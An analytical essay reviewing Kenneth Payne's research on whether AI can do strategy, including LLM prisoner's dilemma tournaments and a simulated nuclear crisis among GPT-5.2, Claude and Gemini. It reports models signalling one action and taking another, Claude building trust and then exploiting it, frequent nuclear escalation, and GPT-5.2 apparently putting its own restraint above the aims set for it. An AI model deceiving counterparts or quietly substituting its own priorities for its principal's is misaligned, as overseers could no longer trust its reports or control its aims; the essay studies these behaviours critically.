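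*I, Warbot* includes a thought experiment about such a team, which Payne called the "Universal Schelling Machine". Salisbury found that it raised more questions than it answered, such as whether the people would trust the machine too much or too little. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes how such a team could fail even with a careful commander. Aircraft are running out of fuel, and an AI highlights one building on a targeting screen. The commander can refuse, but never sees the options the software has filtered out.

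In 2026 War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, questioned the idea that people and machines perform better together. The usual reasoning is that each has abilities the other lacks, so a team of both has more abilities than either alone and will perform better. That conclusion does not follow if slow human decisions hold up a system that has to work at machine speed. This is more of a worry in missile defence than in the choice to go to war, which leaders can often take days to make, so Payne's proposal is most convincing at the strategic level, where he made it.

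### Can narrow AI command at all?

Hunter and Bowen reject more of this than Payne's other critics do. They argue that AI will be of limited use in command at both the tactical and strategic levels, and that more data or computing power will not help. Machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, but they believe command needs abduction, which looks for the best explanation of the available evidence.

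Suppose the enemy's guns fall silent one night. Someone reasoning by induction might predict a retreat, because silence has usually meant a retreat before. A commander using abduction would ask what could explain the silence this time. The cause might be a retreat, a shortage of shells or a trap, and it might be something that has never happened before.

Hunter and Bowen also think that Payne neglects undecidability, which means that no algorithm can solve every case of certain problems. They cite a proof that this is true even of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, because players can set up positions for which no algorithm can always determine the winner. But human commanders have no method that works for every war either, and both they and machines need only do well enough in the war they are fighting.

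The functionalist reply to the point about induction is that machines should be judged by their performance rather than their inner experience. If a machine regularly found the right explanation for the silent guns, it would hardly matter whether its designers called the process induction. How a system learned does not determine what it can do afterwards. Children learn to speak from examples and then say things nobody has said before. OpenAI's models learned from existing mathematics and then proved a new result.

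This reply convincingly answers the claim that machines can never command, but it does not help an army decide whether to trust a particular machine now. Wars are too few and too different to give a good record of performance. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that past performance is not a sufficient test, and that armies should ask whether a system fits its surroundings well enough to support sound judgment. Armies also promote human generals on thin evidence, much of it from peacetime, but they have centuries of experience of how generals go wrong.

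## Do his experiments with language models undo the distinction?

When Payne wrote *I, Warbot*, no machine existed that he could sensibly ask to make strategy. Large language models changed that because one model can discuss a bluff, an alliance and a missile deployment without separate training for each, although it is not AGI. Payne first gave them a very simple strategic problem.

### The prisoner's dilemma tournaments

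In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but a victim who meets the defector again can retaliate.

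Whether cooperation pays therefore depends on how long the game is likely to last. Suppose the opponent cooperates until someone betrays it and then defects for good, and each round has a chance *p* of being the last. Cooperating throughout earns 3/*p* on average, while defecting throughout earns 5 once and then 1 a round. Cooperation does at least as well when

$$\frac{3}{p} \ge 5 + \frac{1-p}{p}, \quad \text{that is, when } p \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

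At *p* = 10%, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting 14. At 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting about 5.3. (The tournaments also stopped every match after 30 rounds, which barely changes these sums.)

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments, with *p* set at 10%, 25% or 75%. Most of them mixed two language models with ten classic programmed strategies. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase, and weak ones died out. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each.

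Each company's models had a recognisable style. In the 75% tournament, Google's Gemini cooperated only 2.2% of the time and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. OpenAI's model cooperated 95.7% of the time and died out. Anthropic's Claude, which played only in the last tournament, was the most forgiving.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning rather than just remembering, because random endings and unfamiliar opponents made it hard to recall the right move. This is only partly convincing, since the models could have learned from game theory textbooks that short games favour defection. Still, Gemini applied that lesson at the right moment, while OpenAI's model, given the same instructions, did not. The models were small even by 2025 standards, and each tournament ran only once. The game also has two moves and a known table of scores, which makes it even more of a "toy universe"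 than Go.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence*, Payne's February 2026 paper, came closer to strategy as he defines it. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Every turn had three phases:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the crisis, the opponent's credibility and both sides' ability to predict each other.
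2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and said how confident it was.
3. **Decision.** It chose a public signal of what it meant to do and, separately, an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to anticipate the other. They chose from an escalation ladder, a list of 30 possible actions ordered by severity, each with a numerical score. Eight were concessions, the most extreme being complete surrender at −95. Conventional war reached 100, the first use of a nuclear weapon scored 450 and all-out nuclear war scored 1000. The models were given descriptions of the options but not the scores.

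The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also added accidents. When a model chose an action at 125 or above, the software had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended games won | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
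| Deadline games won | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that roughly matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average forecast error, in ladder points | 85 | 97 | 149 |

*Games against other models only for wins; all games for the other rows.*

Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. The figure may be slightly too high, because it counts every action at 450 or above on the escalation ladder, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice by accident. Nuclear use rarely made an opponent back down. No model chose a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

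GPT-5.2 changed most between the two kinds of game. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won 75% of its deadline games, and it crossed the 450 mark in all of those. If its six wins and six losses had been distributed at random, it would have lost all four open-ended games only about 3% of the time.

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadline may not be the right one either. Payne's open-ended games had stories about alliances and rising powers, while the stories in his deadline games included a planned coup and an expected nuclear attack. He accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. An appendix mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the nuclear-attack scenario without an enforced deadline. That supports Payne's explanation, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

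### GPT-5.2's last turns in one game

The Regime Survival scenario tells each leader that the enemy is plotting to overthrow the government, and it ends after 20 turns. In one of these games GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini as the deadline approached:

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's action |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175, move tactical nuclear weapons forward | 175 |
| 18 | 350, threaten the enemy's forces with nuclear attack | 80, a major conventional offensive |
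| 19 | 725, several tactical nuclear strikes | Chose 725, but an accident made it 1000 |

On turn 19, GPT-5.2 described its choice as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident turned it into a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

Some of the paper's footnotes give GPT-5.2's choice as 1000, but the main text and the appendix on GPT-5.2 give it as 725. The rules support 725, because the largest accident the software allowed was three rungs, and the three rungs above 725 are 850, 950 and 1000. The footnotes probably report the final action as the choice.

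Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional effort, which scored 100, so its forecast was 625 points too low even before the accident. It had inferred from the frequent differences between GPT-5.2's words and actions that GPT-5.2 was bluffing.

Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. The reasons he quotes from GPT-5.2 on turn 19 are about the deadline, the lost territory and the danger of a coup. GPT-5.2 also signalled the action it then chose, so it didn't lie on that turn. It looks more like a player running out of time than one carrying out a long deception.

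### Reading and deceiving an opponent

Claude's play is better evidence of deception. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time low on the ladder, but went beyond them 70% of the time between 200 and 500. In one game it signalled 175 and chose 850. Payne describes this pattern as building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

The models were clearly willing to signal one action and take another, but the rules make it hard to tell how much this deceived their opponents. One appendix describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but another specifies that each side saw the other's signal only on the next turn, along with the action the other side had taken. If so, a false signal could not mislead an opponent about the move it described, only about what kind of leader Claude was.

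The models also reasoned about their opponents' minds. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had bluffed about nuclear weapons and kept backing down, which was largely true in the open-ended games. Payne calls such reasoning spontaneous, but the instructions for the reflection phase called for it.

The models also had profiles of the leaders they played. One leader was cautious and intellectual, and the other was unpredictable, with a decision style of "Intuitive with bravado". When Gemini described its own style as "intuitive with bravado", it was repeating its briefing. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the profiles did not cause the differences between models, but it does not show that a model would think about an opponent's mind without being asked.

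The forecast errors are harder to interpret than they look, because the steps on the ladder are unevenly spaced. A formal protest is at 3 and a full-scale conventional assault at 80, so a forecaster who expected a protest and got an assault would be off by 77 points, less than the 125 points for a one-step error between 725 and 850. Payne also does not report how accurate a forecaster would be if it always predicted that the opponent would repeat its last action, which would be a useful baseline.

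The largest mistakes came when an opponent suddenly changed its behaviour. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude led by almost 4 points and needed a lead of 5 to win outright. It thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident.

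This is still a change from 2021, when Payne thought that judging intent required empathy. These models could infer a good deal about an opponent from its record, and they failed much as Khrushchev did over Cuba. The experiment cannot show whether people would have done better, because no people played.

### Invention and aims

The simulation provides little evidence on Payne's other doubt, whether machines can be creative, because the models had to choose their actions from a set list. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the ladder has no rung for a trade like that. The models could write anything in their public statements, but only their actions changed control of territory.

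Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came slightly closer to testing invention. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, then repeated a small sample with "None of the above" added, and asked any model that chose it what it would do instead. Models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. The alternatives they proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example by backing diplomacy with pressure. In Boden's terms, the models were combining ideas rather than going beyond the rules. But the questions were short, and nobody had asked the models to be inventive.

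The simulation gives more evidence on whether a machine shares its user's aims. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often recognised that it was losing and still held back. In one game it wrote that it wanted to recover territory while "avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Payne suspects that this restraint came from its training, in which people rate a model's answers and may reward it for avoiding harm. He cannot prove this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

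If he is right, this is a version of the principal-agent problem, because a government might believe its adviser was committed to winning when the adviser actually put restraint first, at least until a deadline approached.

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "appeared pathologically passive" in open-ended games, but he rejects that label for the model as a whole and calls it a "conditional pacifist". Its restraint in those games is also defensible. When it played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and the territorial balance hardly moved. Many governments would welcome that outcome. Payne also notes that the code never explicitly specified the models' ultimate goal. GPT-5.2 did badly by the simulation's scoring, but a leader who gives up a disputed province to avoid nuclear war has not necessarily made a strategic mistake.

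### How much the rules explain

The scoring also makes the amount of escalation less surprising. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, so escalating was usually how a side won. Payne takes the results as support for Herman Kahn, the American strategist whose escalation ladder inspired the simulation. Kahn argued that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, but the simulation's rules had largely built in that advantage.

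A knockout also ended the game at once, so a side that won with a nuclear strike never faced retaliation. In reality, fear of retaliation is the main reason not to strike, and Jervis's argument depended on it.

Some of the scenarios strongly encouraged nuclear war. In the one about an expected attack, leaders were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in several they were told that backing down would bring further defeats. It is not very surprising that no model made a concession under those instructions. The open-ended scenarios were less extreme, but Claude and Gemini still escalated in them.

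Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to give statistical confidence in every finding. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that he ran all of them in English. That could matter because some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of this research.

### What a game between machines can show

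The best-known criticism came in April 2026 from Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at Berkeley. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie 2026) praises the design but calls it a "category error" to treat such games as wargames. Wargames exist to study how people make decisions under pressure, while a game between language models produces data about the models.

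This is a strong objection to some of Payne's conclusions. He uses the results to challenge theories about how states behave, and suggests that the human taboo on nuclear weapons may be more fragile than it looks. We cannot learn that from the games. But data about language models is what we need to find out whether a machine can do strategy, so the objection matters much less for his older distinction.

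Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation. Models learn from published writing, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, but express their doubts in private. A model's training data would therefore contain many threats and few accounts of how to accept defeat. This is plausible, but it does not explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games, since it was presumably trained on much of the same material. League and Dawson (2026) ran another game in which AI players led two nuclear powers, and they answer "We Don't Know" in the full title of their article, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

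The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues seems at first to contradict Payne. They wrote 151 scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and to threaten their use in 8–22%, depending on the model.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from what each study counted. Jensen and colleagues counted answers, while Payne counted games, and an average game in his simulation had about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

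$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 47\%$$

Payne's models still used nuclear weapons more readily than that. But one of his tables lists only 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 choices, or 11%. The rest of the gap may come from the scoring, the scenarios and the way each side's escalation provoked the other. Payne's design has the advantage of including that last effect, which a single question cannot test.

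The benchmark also gives a reason to be careful with Payne's portraits of each model, because a style that appears in a handful of games between invented countries may not be a stable trait. The models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. GPT-5.2, one of the eight models tested, did so for 47%. Answers also varied by country, with models choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

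### Payne's view in 2026

Payne now gives machines more credit as strategists than he did in 2021. In his February 2026 essay, he wrote that all three models "understand that strategy is psychology" and described their attempts to judge each other as the "dance of minds" that strategy is all about. *AI Arms and Influence* groups *I, Warbot* with earlier books that had to theorise about how AI makes decisions without data.

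Payne has kept part of his older argument. The paper summarises *I, Warbot* as saying that machines lack the bodily and emotional basis of human judgement, "for better and for worse", and suggests that models may treat nuclear weapons so casually because they feel no fear. But it also cites research, including his own, suggesting that emotional biases can be embedded in language. The title of one of his 2025 papers says that prospect theory "emerges in large language models". In 2018, Payne had thought machines might not share the human bias about losses that prospect theory describes.

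Payne's view of what machines should be allowed to do has changed less. He writes that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT" and expects AI to take part soon in combat decisions "lower down the escalation ladder". He also expects it to help with choosing targets, assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis. The last two involve judging what an enemy will do next, and he once gave the need for that judgement as a reason for keeping people in charge of strategy.
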